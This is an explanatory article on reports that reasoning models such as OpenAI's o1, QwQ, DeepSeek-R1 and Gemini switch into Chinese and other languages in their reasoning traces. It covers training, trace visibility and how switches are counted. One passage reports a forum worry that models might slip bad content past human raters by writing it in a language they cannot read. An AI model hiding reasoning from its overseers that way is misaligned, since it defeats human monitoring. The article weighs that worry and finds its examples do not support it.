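# Public reports of reasoning models switching into Chinese and other languages while thinking

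## What does it mean to say that a model thinks in Chinese?

Language switching is an unrequested change of language in the text an AI model writes while it works on a problem. People often say that the model "thinks in Chinese". Papers also call it language mixing or code-switching, the linguists' term for what bilingual speakers do in conversation. It drew public attention in late 2024 and early 2025, when people who had put questions in English to OpenAI's o1, Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek's R1 or Google's Gemini posted examples in which part of the working was in Chinese or another language. OpenAI gave no public explanation for o1 when the reports appeared, so what researchers know about the causes comes from other models.

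All of these are reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

### Tokens, training and the trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that range from a single character to a whole word. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer divides text into tokens, and the same meaning can take more tokens in one language than in another. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that "undefined" is one token for QwQ, while either of the usual Chinese equivalents takes two. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vocabulary includes both Chinese and English tokens, so either can come next at any step.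 The model continues an English sentence in English only because training has made English tokens far more probable at that point.

Those probabilities come from three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web and in many languages. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example responses, which are mostly in one language because people chose them to be readable. (Developers often add training on human ratings, which also favors responses in one language.) In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the right attempts more probable. This process evaluates only the final answer, not the steps before it. If a successful attempt contains a Chinese sentence,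 that sentence becomes more probable along with the rest, unless the developer adds a separate reward for the language of the trace, as DeepSeek did for R1.

OpenAI has published only an outline of how it trained o1. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it, OpenAI (2024) described pretraining on public data, proprietary data from partnerships, and datasets built in-house, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought.

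Suppose someone asks, in English, for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. An invented trace with a switch in it might read:

> I need the sum of 1 to 20. The numbers pair up: 1 with 20, 2 with 19, and so on.
>
> 每对的和是 21，一共有 10 对。
>
> So the total is 210. Let me check with the formula: 20 × 21 / 2 = 210. Yes, it matches.

The middle line means "The sum of each pair is 21, and there are 10 pairs in all." After the trace, the model answers in English that the sum is 210. Real traces are much longer, often thousands of tokens.

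"Thinks" is a loose word here. The trace is text, but the model produces each token through numerical computation, which need not favour the trace's language. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, examined this with the logit lens, a technique that shows which token a model would favour if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. They gave Hindi logic puzzles to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Tokens in Latin script dominated the intermediate layers, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the last ones. The public reports are about the written trace, or whatever the product showed in its place.

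### What users could see

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and withheld the raw traces. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. People using ChatGPT saw a summary of the reasoning instead, written by a separate model. Developers who used o1 in their own software through the API saw less. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that they paid for the reasoning tokens without getting to see them. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested o1 for deceptive behaviour before release, had no access to the raw traces either. According to OpenAI, it prompted the model for brief summaries of its reasoning instead.

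Unlike OpenAI, the Chinese developers let users see their models' reasoning. DeepSeek (2024) advertised a "transparent thought process in real-time" when it opened R1-Lite-Preview to the public on 20 November 2024. R1 followed in January 2025, with weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that anyone may download. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview at about the same time as DeepSeek's preview; OpenRouter's *QwQ 32B Preview* (2024), a page on a service that gives access to many developers' models, dates from 28 November. Qwen put language mixing first in the model's list of known limitations. With open weights, a user can see every token, and a sceptic can load the same model and repeat the question, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with a report about o1.

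The date of a report about Gemini matters because Google has changed how much of the model's reasoning users can see. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024. Maginative's *Google Unveils Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking* described its reasoning as fully visible, both in the API and in AI Studio, Google's web workbench for developers. Google later removed the raw thoughts from the API but left them in AI Studio. In May 2025 it replaced the raw thoughts in AI Studio with summaries, and developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. A Google reply in the thread, which TechIssuesToday attributes to the product lead Logan Kilpatrick, said that the API had carried no raw thoughts for some months. It called the summary "purely cosmetic" because the model still reasoned in full and the summary came afterwards. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's current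 developer guide, the API still outputs only the summary. Chinese text copied from AI Studio in March 2025 is therefore part of the raw thoughts, unlike text copied that June, which is from a summary.

Anthropic's case is less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed its raw traces. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models on 22 May 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long traces. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reported this simply as a move to summaries. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 4*, about 5 percent of traces needed condensing, and most of the rest were short enough to show in full. By October 2025, however, Anthropic's developer documentation, *Extended thinking*, described the API as returning a summary for Claude 4 models, with no exception for short traces, and added that the first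 few lines were more verbose.

The two accounts are consistent if a short trace was shown unchanged, but that is a guess. Commenters in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* noticed that the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer included Anthropic's statement that summarizing was rare. One of them suspected that summarizing had become more common, or universal. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, makes clear that as of late 2026 no setting returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and the newest models return no thinking text at all unless a developer asks for it. Foreign text in the visible thinking of Claude Opus 4 in mid-2025 was therefore probably in the trace itself, while foreign text in the visible thinking of a current Claude model can only come from a summary.

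### Four events that reports confuse

People use "it switched to Chinese" to describe four different events: a switch in the trace, a switch in the summary, a switch in the final answer, and a breakdown into garbled text.

The invented example describes a switch in the trace, which is also what most of the research is about. A switch can be as short as one word. Li and colleagues show an English line from QwQ about a pair of triangles in which only the word "similar" is in Chinese. In other cases, the model switched after running into trouble with a problem and stayed in the second language from then on.

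A switch in the summary is weaker evidence, because either of two models could have caused it. The trace may have contained Chinese that the summarizer kept, or the trace may have been entirely in English and the summarizer switched to Chinese while condensing it. A summarizer that writes in the user's language will also translate a Chinese passage into English without leaving a sign of it, so a summary wholly in English is poor evidence that the trace was in English. Chinese in the summary of an English conversation does make Chinese in the trace more likely, since little else would lead the summarizer to leave the user's language. But it doesn't show where the Chinese passage began or how long it was, since one Chinese heading might stand for a single word or a page.

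How strongly a Chinese summary suggests a Chinese trace depends on how often the summarizer switches languages by itself, and OpenAI has published nothing that would settle this. The o1 system card reports tests of the summarizer for disallowed content and copied training data. OpenAI also used the same summarizer for o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 at its launch. If that summarizer tends to switch languages, the switches would have shown up in all three products, so similar reports from users of each are not independent evidence about the traces.

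Switching languages in the final answer is different from switching in the trace. Wang and colleagues compared traces with answers across a dozen reasoning models and found that the answers stayed much closer to the language of the question. They attribute this to training that rewards or supervises the answer but not the reasoning steps. A Chinese reply to an English question is a real fault, but the reply alone doesn't show which language the trace was in.

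Garbled text doesn't make sense, whether or not the language changes. It may mix fragments from several scripts in one line, or it may be entirely in English. One commenter on *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* recalls the phrase "disclaim illusion watchers" from traces of OpenAI's o3. Another quotes a study in which R1, R1-Zero (an earlier experimental version of R1) and QwQ had the least legible traces of the models tested. Those models are also known for switching languages, so it is easy to confuse switching with garbling. A fair test is whether the text can be translated into a coherent argument, which garbled text can't be. In the invented trace, the Chinese line supplies the 21 and the 10 that the last line multiplies, and a translator could put it into English without changing the argument.

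### How researchers count switches

A screenshot shows that a switch happened once, but measuring how common switching is requires all the traces, including the unremarkable ones that people don't post. Li and colleagues use three measures that recur in this literature: the share of problems whose response contains a switch, the average number of switches per problem (counting each direction), and the share of tokens in a language other than the prompt's. They first remove formulas, which don't belong to any particular language.

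If we count each English word and each Chinese character as one token and ignore numbers and symbols, the invented trace has 27 English tokens and 9 Chinese tokens. It switches twice, once into Chinese and once back. The table gives the results for this trace and for a variant whose middle line is in German: "Die Summe jedes Paares ist 21, und es gibt 10 Paare."

| Measure | Chinese middle line | German middle line |
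|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with a switch | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Switches per problem | 2 | 2 |
| Share of tokens outside the prompt's language | 9 of 36 (25%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Share of letters and characters outside the Latin script | 9 of 99 (9%) | 0 of 126 (0%) |

If the same model answered nine more questions entirely in English, the share of problems would fall to 10 percent and the average to 0.2 switches per problem. The token share also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that stored 一共 ("in all") as a single token would give 8 of 35 tokens, or 23 percent.

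The measures can also give very different results on real data. When Li and colleagues ran QwQ-32B-Preview on 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, 77.4 percent of the responses contained a switch, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, yet only 4.28 percent of the tokens were in English. On the same problems in English, 0.6 percent of the responses contained a switch. A trace written entirely in Chinese after a question in English would contain no switching point, so only the token share would show the change of language.

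Wang and colleagues measure language mixing by line instead of by token. A program called fastText predicts the language of each line, and they compute the entropy of the mix, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each language's share. Entropy is zero when every line is in one language and rises as the mix becomes more even. The invented trace, two-thirds English and one-third Chinese, scores 0.64 with natural logarithms. This method can miss a single Chinese word in an English line. When fastText's confidence is below 50 percent, the line counts as unknown, and unknown lines often mix languages.

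The zero in the table's last row results from using a count of non-Latin characters to detect language switching. Chinese characters and Latin letters occupy separate ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a few lines of code can separate them without error. French, German and English share an alphabet and even some whole words, such as "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English. Li and colleagues could sort tokens by whether they fell within ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters and symbols, because they studied only Chinese and English. On a French trace, the same test would detect only the accented characters, and it would detect nothing in the German line above, which has no accents. A count of non-Latin characters therefore gives a minimum for switching in general. Human readers probably miss switches between Latin-script languages too, since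 someone scrolling through an English trace will notice a line of Chinese but may miss a clause of German.

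## What did users of OpenAI's o1 report?

Public reports about o1 consist of forum comments from late 2024, posts on X and Reddit from January 2025, and news articles that quoted those posts. The foreign text appeared in ChatGPT's reasoning summaries, not in raw traces. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), dated 5 December, describes o1 as the successor to o1-preview, and o1-mini as a faster version suited to coding. Users often called any of these models "o1", so a report about "o1" may refer to any of the three. One of the best-known posts is about o1 pro, a version that uses more computation for each answer.

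### Comments on o1-preview in late 2024

Users noticed within days of o1-preview's release that its summaries could contain stray text. One user ran the same content-scoring task ten times over the first weekend and recorded the results in a table. Four of the ten summaries contained stray words or names, including "iphy", "cRipplekin FCC" and the name "Gary", which wasn't in the input. A fifth gave a different score from the one in the answer. None of the errors were in another language, and the user couldn't tell whether they came from the summarizer or the hidden trace.

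Another user played chess against o1-preview and found the displayed reasoning in German, full of typos and ungrammatical phrases, with some English and French mixed in. The user took this for the model's hidden thoughts and guessed that the German came from the account's payment details. A second person in the discussion thought it more likely that the summarizer was translating because the customer appeared to be German. If so, the German wasn't a language switch, and its poor quality is little evidence about o1-preview. Even the display's label, "Gedanken zu 6 Sekunden" ("thoughts about 6 seconds"), was apparently a mistranslation of "thought for 6 seconds". The French is harder to explain, because nothing in the user's account points to French.

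The clearest early reports of o1 switching into Chinese are two comments in a forum thread about DeepSeek's new model, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), which began on 20 November. People in the thread were discussing Chinese characters in the DeepSeek model's reasoning, and one commenter replied that o1 also switched into Chinese, Japanese and other languages that the commenter couldn't recognise or recall. The switch was usually "an entire paragraph not a word", and the passages seemed to make sense in context once translated. Another commenter reported seeing Chinese characters in o1-preview "all the time", and occasionally French.

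Neither comment is dated, but the second refers to o1-preview in the present tense, so it was probably written before o1 replaced that model on 5 December. If so, it came a month before the posts that made the news, and its writer was not repeating a popular story. The first comment is evidence that the passages were not garbled, because its writer had translated them and they made sense. But that writer was relying on memory, and neither commenter gave the prompt or the language of the answer. "All the time" may also describe few cases, since someone else in the thread said subscribers were limited to 30 o1-preview messages a week.

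### Posts on X and Reddit in January 2025

On 5 January 2025 an X user called Nero asked why "my gpt o1" was "thinking in chinese, lol", and tagged OpenAI and ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*, neither account replied.

Rishab Jain's post of 9 January gave more detail. Jain asked why o1 pro had "randomly" started thinking in Chinese, attached an image, and added that the conversation ran to five or more messages with no Chinese in any of them. The absence of Chinese is relevant because a single foreign word can change the language a model uses. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that writes no reasoning trace. Asked to describe a lion in various mixtures of French and English, it answered in French unless every word of the question was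 English. Even "Can you describe un lion?" got a French reply. But when the reader asked what "je ne sais quoi" means, a French phrase common in English, most of the replies were in English. A stray Chinese word might have had a similar effect on o1 pro, but Jain reported none in the conversation. Jain's account doesn't rule out influences from outside the conversation, such as the payment details that the chess player suspected.

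Also on 9 January, Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the latest models "often" switched to Chinese in the middle of hard reasoning. He was describing recent models in general, not o1 in particular, and gave no count. TechSpot quotes a Reddit user who said the model "randomly started thinking in Chinese halfway through", but the article gives no date or prompt.

The table lists the individual reports of foreign text in o1's reasoning.

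| Date | Reporter | Model named | Prompt | Language of the switch | Length of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 September 2024 | Chess player | o1-preview | A game of chess | English and French, within German text | Fragments |
| 20 November 2024 or later | First forum commenter | o1 | Not given | Chinese, Japanese, others | Usually a paragraph |
| 20 November 2024 or later | Second forum commenter | o1-preview | Not given | Chinese, occasionally French | Not given |
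| 5 January 2025 | Nero | o1 | Not given | Chinese | Not given |
| 9 January 2025 | Rishab Jain | o1 pro | Not given, but no Chinese in five or more messages | Chinese | Not given |
| By mid-January 2025 | Reddit user | o1 | Not given | Chinese | Began "halfway through" |

None of these people is quoted as mentioning the language of the final answer. The press reported that the answers were in English. TechSpot described o1 as starting to reason in English, switching to another language and then answering in English, on tasks from simple counting to complex problems. It gave no example of either kind.

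### What the news coverage added

TechCrunch interviewed several researchers for its article, which Slashdot excerpted on 14 January and other outlets drew on. It reported that o1 sometimes "thought" in Chinese, Persian or some other language even when the question was in English. The evidence for Persian is weaker than for Chinese, because the article mentions Persian but none of the users quoted in the coverage do. The evidence for Hindi and Thai is weaker still. It comes from unnamed experts who argued against one of the explanations by saying that o1 was just as likely to switch to those languages as to Chinese. The excerpt contains no figures to support that comparison.

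Gizmodo wrote that users had seen "Mandarin and Cantonese". These are spoken varieties of Chinese, and most written Chinese follows a standard based on Mandarin. A reader can recognise written Cantonese only by certain words and characters. Gizmodo showed no text containing these, and neither of the users it quoted had mentioned Cantonese. Rusanov (2025), in *ChatGPT «thinks» in Chinese*, repeated the claim on 16 January and gave Gizmodo as the source, so it adds no evidence.

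Inside Telecom's *ChatGPT o1’s AI Reasoning Switches from English to Chinese*, a second-hand account of a Forbes article, describes the model switching briefly into Chinese or French before returning to English. It presents the switching as an event on 12 January, a week after Nero's post, and mentions speculation about software glitches and outside interference. This source is weak, but French is still better supported than Persian because two users of o1-preview had already reported French.

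The articles were also vague about how much of the reasoning was in another language. The Slashdot reader who tried the lion questions wondered whether "thinks in" Chinese meant that all or only some of the intermediate text was Chinese. Of the individual reports, only the forum comment about whole paragraphs comes close to answering that.

One explanation was that the model had been trained on Chinese data. Xiao thought this data came from data vendors, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested it came from open datasets. Other explanations were that switching languages saves tokens, that certain languages suit certain problems better, that the model had formed associations in training, and that it was hallucinating.

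### OpenAI's silence

Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate explanation. TechSpot reported that the company had made no official statement, and Rusanov wrote that it had answered neither users nor journalists. Rusanov added that OpenAI might not know the cause. That is possible, but the company would have had reason to stay silent even if it did know, because it had already cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the traces, and an explanation might have revealed something about its training. Its silence is therefore not evidence for any of the explanations.

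In February 2025 OpenAI discussed the language of displayed reasoning, but for a newer model, o3-mini. It had begun showing users more of that model's reasoning soon after DeepSeek released R1 with visible traces. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI said that it still hid the raw trace because it was "hard to understand". An added processing step removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and let non-English users read the reasoning in their native language. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, also reported that a company representative said the step translated the reasoning into the user's language.

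As quoted, OpenAI mentioned neither o1 nor Chinese. A trace could be hard to understand because it mixes languages, is very long or is full of shorthand, and the company didn't say which it meant. Because of the translation step, if o3-mini wrote a Chinese passage while working on an English question, the user would probably have seen it in English. A lack of complaints about o3-mini would therefore be poor evidence that OpenAI had stopped the switching.

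### Could an outsider check the reports?

Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told TechCrunch that this type of observation is "impossible to back up due to how opaque these models are", and called this one of many reasons for companies to be open about how they build AI systems.

Gizmodo took Soldaini's objection to be about causes, and on that reading he was right. Outsiders couldn't look at o1's training data to check whether Chinese data vendors were responsible, or count the tokens in its trace to check whether it was saving tokens. But if "observation" also means the switching itself, the objection goes too far, because anyone with a subscription could put questions to the same product and watch for Chinese in the summaries. They couldn't repeat a particular case, though, because the posts quoted in the press came without their prompts, the model's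 choice of tokens varies from one run to the next, and OpenAI could change the model or the summarizer at any time.

OpenAI published a few complete traces when it announced o1-preview. A forum commenter who had read them saw no gibberish and thought the strange summaries probably reflected a weak summarizer. But OpenAI chose those traces, and a company is unlikely to announce a model with a trace that changes language halfway. OpenAI could also have measured how often the summaries switched languages. It did measure how often the summarizer added disallowed content, which was in 0.06 percent of cases with o1-preview.

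### Why the posts give no rate

The reports are good evidence that the behaviour occurred. A single image is easy to fake, but several people described Chinese in the reasoning of o1-preview, o1 and o1 pro. At least one person probably did so before the press covered the story, and OpenAI does not appear to have disputed it.

Users' posts are no help in estimating how often o1 switched languages. The number of posts depends on how many conversations people had with o1, how often it switched, and what share of the switches someone noticed and posted. Outsiders could see only the posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million conversations led to ten posts. If o1 switched in one conversation in 1,000, there were 10,000 switches and users posted one in every 1,000 of them. If it switched in one in 100,000, there were only 100 switches and users posted one in ten. Either posting rate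 is believable. Many users would never have seen a switch, because the summary stayed collapsed until they opened it, and Gizmodo assumed that most people read only the final answer.

The same problem affects comparisons between languages. If o1 had switched to Chinese and French equally often, but users were ten times as likely to notice and post the Chinese, there would have been ten times as many posts about Chinese. Some reporters may also have named the wrong language. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so a person who reads neither language could easily mistake Japanese for Chinese. The forum commenter who listed both said they had also seen languages they couldn't identify. The posts therefore don't show that o1 switched to Chinese more often than to any other language, although several of the explanations depend on this.

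The cluster of posts in January does not show that switching had become more common. OpenAI had released o1 and o1 pro only a month earlier, so more people were using them, and each widely read post would have prompted other users to open the reasoning summaries in their own chats.

The user who ran one task ten times in September 2024 kept every result, which is necessary for calculating a rate, and recorded no foreign text. But ten runs are far too few to establish how often switches occurred. If one summary in ten contained a switch, ten runs would still show none about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A hundred runs would almost certainly include a switch if the rate were one in ten, but would still show none 37 percent of the time if it were one in a hundred. At 30 messages a week, a hundred runs would have taken a subscriber more than three weeks and given a rate for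 summaries, not for traces.

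## What did users and developers of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 report?

People were already discussing Chinese text in the reasoning of QwQ and DeepSeek's first reasoning model in November 2024, about six weeks before Nero and Jain posted about o1. QwQ's developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, released QwQ-32B-Preview in the last week of that month and warned on its model card (the documentation page released with the weights) that the model might mix languages or switch between them unexpectedly. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* reported this warning and two others, about endless loops and weak common sense, and called all three "common pitfalls" of such models.

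Qwen's warning is stronger evidence than a user's screenshot, because Qwen had seen far more of the model's output than any user and had little reason to report a fault that hardly ever occurred. But Qwen did not say how often the model switched languages or why.

### QwQ's first users

In *QwQ*, Willison (2024) described running a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B-Preview on three English prompts on 27 November. The model counted the r's in "strawberry" in English, and Willison mentioned no Chinese in its work on a Python function. The third prompt asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format for images, and the model wrote in Simplified Chinese from the first sentence. It restated the task, wrote that it first needed to understand what SVG was, discussed pelicans and bicycles at length, and produced the drawing after 227 seconds. The model did not separate its reasoning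 from its answer, so the language changed in both.

Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the site where Qwen published the weights, described a different pattern on X. QwQ switched to Chinese when it needed to "really think" about something, Chaumond wrote, and then switched back to English. (A commenter elsewhere found the wording of QwQ's Chinese unnatural.)

Chaumond's description includes the theory that difficulty causes the switch to Chinese. Willison's case fits this theory poorly, because QwQ began writing in Chinese before it had done any work on the drawing. Even many switches on hard problems wouldn't prove the theory, since hard problems lead to longer traces, which have more places to switch. If a model had a fixed 1-in-10,000 chance of switching at every token, however hard the step, a trace of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one switch about 10 percent of the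 time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 63 percent of the time. A fair test would compare the rate of switching per token on hard and easy steps.

### Chinese words in DeepSeek's preview model

The most detailed user report from this period is in the 20 November forum thread that also contains the early comments about o1. One commenter reported seeing Chinese characters in 10 to 20 percent of the DeepSeek model's traces. The model was R1-Lite-Preview, the subject of the thread and DeepSeek's only public reasoning model at the time. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article about R1's release, the preview had fewer parameters than R1 and a different base model (the pretrained model that later training builds on). The commenter's figure is therefore not an estimate for R1.

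The commenter had mostly asked questions that touched on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. The commenter gave four examples, with translations by GPT. Three were the short phrases "admitting to being an AI", "mistakenly think" and "functional scope". The longest was a sentence about seeing a lifelike robot while understanding that a program controls it.

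The commenter judged all four to be direct translations of the English that belonged in the same place, and found no sentence or paragraph that looked unrelated to the rest. "Admitting to being an AI" matched the subject of the questions, though it may sound sinister by itself. Someone else in the thread described a single case from a friend, in which a Chinese verb replaced the English one mid-sentence, and compared it to dropping an English word into a conversation in Hungarian.

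Another participant worried that models might learn to get bad content past human raters by writing it in a language the raters couldn't read. These examples don't support that worry, because the Chinese meant the same as the English it replaced.

The figure of 10 to 20 percent is rough, since the commenter didn't say how many traces it was based on. If the true rate was 15 percent and the commenter read 30 traces, anywhere from one to eight of them (3 to 27 percent) could easily have contained Chinese. Another person tried a few questions and saw no Chinese, but that is too small a sample to contradict the figure. The commenter also didn't know whether the rate would be higher or lower for difficult reasoning problems.

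Most of these switches were only a few characters long, but the commenter who described o1's switches in the same thread said they usually took up a whole paragraph. The two models may have behaved differently, or o1's summaries may have dropped stray words like those DeepSeek's users could see in the trace.

### DeepSeek's notice about R1

DeepSeek did not mention language mixing when it announced the preview in November. Its paper on the full model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists it as a limitation. DeepSeek wrote that it had optimized R1 for Chinese and English, so the model might mix languages when a query was in any other language. For example, it could reason and even reply in English when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. DeepSeek said it aimed to fix this in future updates.

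DeepSeek's admission is narrower than Qwen's, and it doesn't cover the case that made the news, where Chinese appeared in the reasoning for an English question. DeepSeek treated the mixing of English and Chinese as a fault of the earlier R1-Zero. It presented R1 as the remedy on the new model's card, and had added a language consistency reward to R1's training to reduce the mixing.

DeepSeek published no rate for R1 either. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a paper on how reinforcement learning changes the language of reasoning, notes that the company measured neither the extent nor the direction of the drift. In later measurements of a range of reasoning models, mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, which agrees with the notice.

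A complaint from a user of Kagi, a search company that offered R1 in its assistant, closely matches DeepSeek's example. In an undated post, *DeepSeek R1 thinks in the wrong language*, the user described asking R1 in Russian for two plus two, and R1 reasoned in Russian. When the user then asked about three plus three, the reasoning was in English and included a reminder to answer in Russian. The user believed that the switch to English happened after the first question in any conversation, but gave only this example. Kagi may also have added instructions to the conversation that the user couldn't see.

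The complaint is about a switch into English on three plus three, so difficulty is unlikely to explain it. English speakers rarely find English out of place, so their posts will describe many switches into Chinese and almost none into English, even if a model makes both.

### Did the later releases keep the warnings?

Qwen dropped its general warning when it released the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025. On the new model's card, Qwen mentioned language mixing only in its advice on the presence penalty, a setting users can raise to stop the model from repeating itself endlessly. Qwen warned that higher values might cause "occasional language mixing".

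Qwen didn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the output. Well into an English trace, most of the common English words have appeared and their Chinese equivalents have not, so the Chinese words become relatively more likely. At a value of 2, the highest in Qwen's suggested range, the odds of a used token against an unused one fall by a factor of about 7.4 (*e*²), if the other settings are neutral. An English word that was 90 times as likely as its Chinese equivalent would then be only about 12 times as likely. A user who raised the penalty to stop QwQ from looping could therefore have caused the switching, and readers can't rule this out if a report omits the settings.

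The finished QwQ-32B still switched into Chinese. In *Qwen QwQ-32B Reasoning Guide*, Ozen thought Qwen had mostly fixed the problem since the preview, but told users to expect "a sprinkle of Chinese characters" in the reasoning. The remark is credible because Ozen works at Groq, which sells access to the model and has reason to play down its faults. Ozen advised telling the model in the prompt not to use Chinese characters.

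DeepSeek's notice about language switching in R1 is still in the current text of the paper, along with a possible cause in the pretraining data.

### What outsiders could check

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's visible traces, open weights and published training method allowed the close study that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 had prevented. They found that on moral and cultural questions, R1 reasoned for significantly longer when prompted in English than in Chinese, and its answers reflected different cultural values in the two languages. The researchers chose the prompt language, so this wasn't language switching, but it suggests that a change of language can affect more than the wording.

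R1-Lite-Preview's users could read every Chinese word in its reasoning traces in context, but its weights were not open. DeepSeek ran the model on its own servers and could change or withdraw it at any time. QwQ's weights were open, but anyone repeating Willison's prompt would still need the same compressed version he used. His 20-gigabyte download stored about five bits for each of QwQ's 32.5 billion parameters, while developers usually publish sixteen.

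Open weights also made counting switches much faster. Measuring a rate of about 15 percent to within 3 or 4 percentage points takes roughly 400 traces. At 227 seconds each, the time the pelican took, Willison's computer would have produced them in about 25 hours. A ChatGPT subscriber would have needed more than three months under the weekly limit on o1-preview messages. With open weights, Li and colleagues could count QwQ's switches over hundreds of problems.

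Besides counting switches, researchers can give the model its own trace up to the word before a switch and measure how probable the Chinese token was at that point, which a screenshot doesn't show. If the probability was 2 percent, the switch was an unlucky draw that would seldom recur, whereas at 90 percent, something earlier in the text had made Chinese the expected continuation.

R1 was harder to check than QwQ in practice. It has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so most people used it through DeepSeek's app or a service such as Kagi's. DeepSeek also kept the training data private, so outsiders could measure R1's behavior but couldn't check how much Chinese text it was trained on or where that text came from.

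### Why Chinese is less surprising in these models

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the base model's pretraining data in general terms, as 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English. DeepSeek suggests that this data "might be the cause" of the language mixing in R1-Zero, and that R1 may favour the two languages because it reasons better in them. Li and colleagues also treat R1 and QwQ as bilingual, and compare their switching with that of bilingual people.

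A model trained on a lot of mathematics and argument in both Chinese and English gives Chinese tokens some probability even halfway through an English proof. It gives Thai tokens much less, because its training data contains far less Thai. When such a model switches out of English, it is therefore most likely to switch to Chinese.

Training data helps explain why models switch into Chinese in particular, but not why a model switches at one sentence rather than the next, or why R1 reasoned about one Russian sum in Russian and the following one in English. The explanation is also hard to apply to o1, because OpenAI hasn't published how much of o1's training data was Chinese.

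## Which later models were reported to switch languages?

Reports about later models involve more languages than reports about o1, QwQ and R1. Users of Google's Gemini described switches into German, French, Bengali, Thai, Spanish and Italian, and a ChatGPT user found a Bengali phrase in the displayed reasoning of OpenAI's o3-pro. In February 2026, OpenAI published an outside group's count of foreign-script tokens in the traces of one of OpenAI's models, and nobody had such a count for o1.

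### Gemini users on Google's developer forum

The earliest of three threads on the forum, *FEEDBACK*, is about gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-1219, the first version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its last post is dated 26 December 2024, before the January posts about o1. The user wrote that the model tended to switch from English to German or French in the middle of its output. The user lived in France and had a French IP address, but Windows, the code editor and the terminal were in English.

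A model receives only text, so an internet address can affect it only if software puts the location into the prompt. Nobody in the thread showed that this had happened, and a French address wouldn't explain the German. Aider, the coding tool the user worked with, may also have influenced the language, because it has a chat language setting. If aider's prompts requested French until the user set the language to English, the French was not a language switch. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain the German either.

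It isn't clear whether the model switched languages in its trace or its answer. The user first wrote of its "output" and later of a switch "in the middle of its thoughts". Google was still showing the raw thoughts at the time, so the user could have been reading the trace. The user also said that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude didn't do this, but that comparison can only be about answers, because GPT-4o and the Claude models of December 2024 wrote no reasoning trace and OpenAI hid o1's. The user asked for someone at Google to acknowledge the problem, but nobody identifiable as a Google employee did. The suggestions came from another user, who at first thought the conversation was spoken and blamed an accent.

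In *Gemini UNWILLINGLY Speaks Bengali*, a user described Bengali or Thai words, and sometimes whole responses in those languages, in Gemini's answers during conversations that were otherwise in English or Arabic. This happened mostly in literary discussions and "what if" scenarios. The user had seen it in gemini-exp-1206, an experimental model that Google had since withdrawn, and in the January 2025 version of 2.0 Flash Thinking "when the thinking process is skipped". The user knew neither Bengali nor Thai, but Google Translate turned the Bengali into coherent sentences.

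A second user in the thread said that Gemini had started talking in Bengali mid-conversation about the user's internet being down, then carried on as if nothing had happened. Nobody identifiable as a Google employee replied to this thread either.

The third thread, *Language Issue in gemini-2.5-flash-lite-preview-09-2025*, did get an answer. A developer had reported that the model sometimes summarized English PDFs in Spanish, although the prompt explicitly asked for English. The developer had requested these summaries, so the switch was in the model's answer, not in a summary of its reasoning. The developer had reported the same fault in an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that March.

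Someone called Lalit, apparently replying for Google, asked for the prompts and tried to reproduce the problem. Lalit saw it in Gemini 2.5 Flash but got only English from Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer then got the opposite result. Flash-Lite responded in Spanish or Italian, and a preview version of 2.5 Flash gave five correct responses in English.

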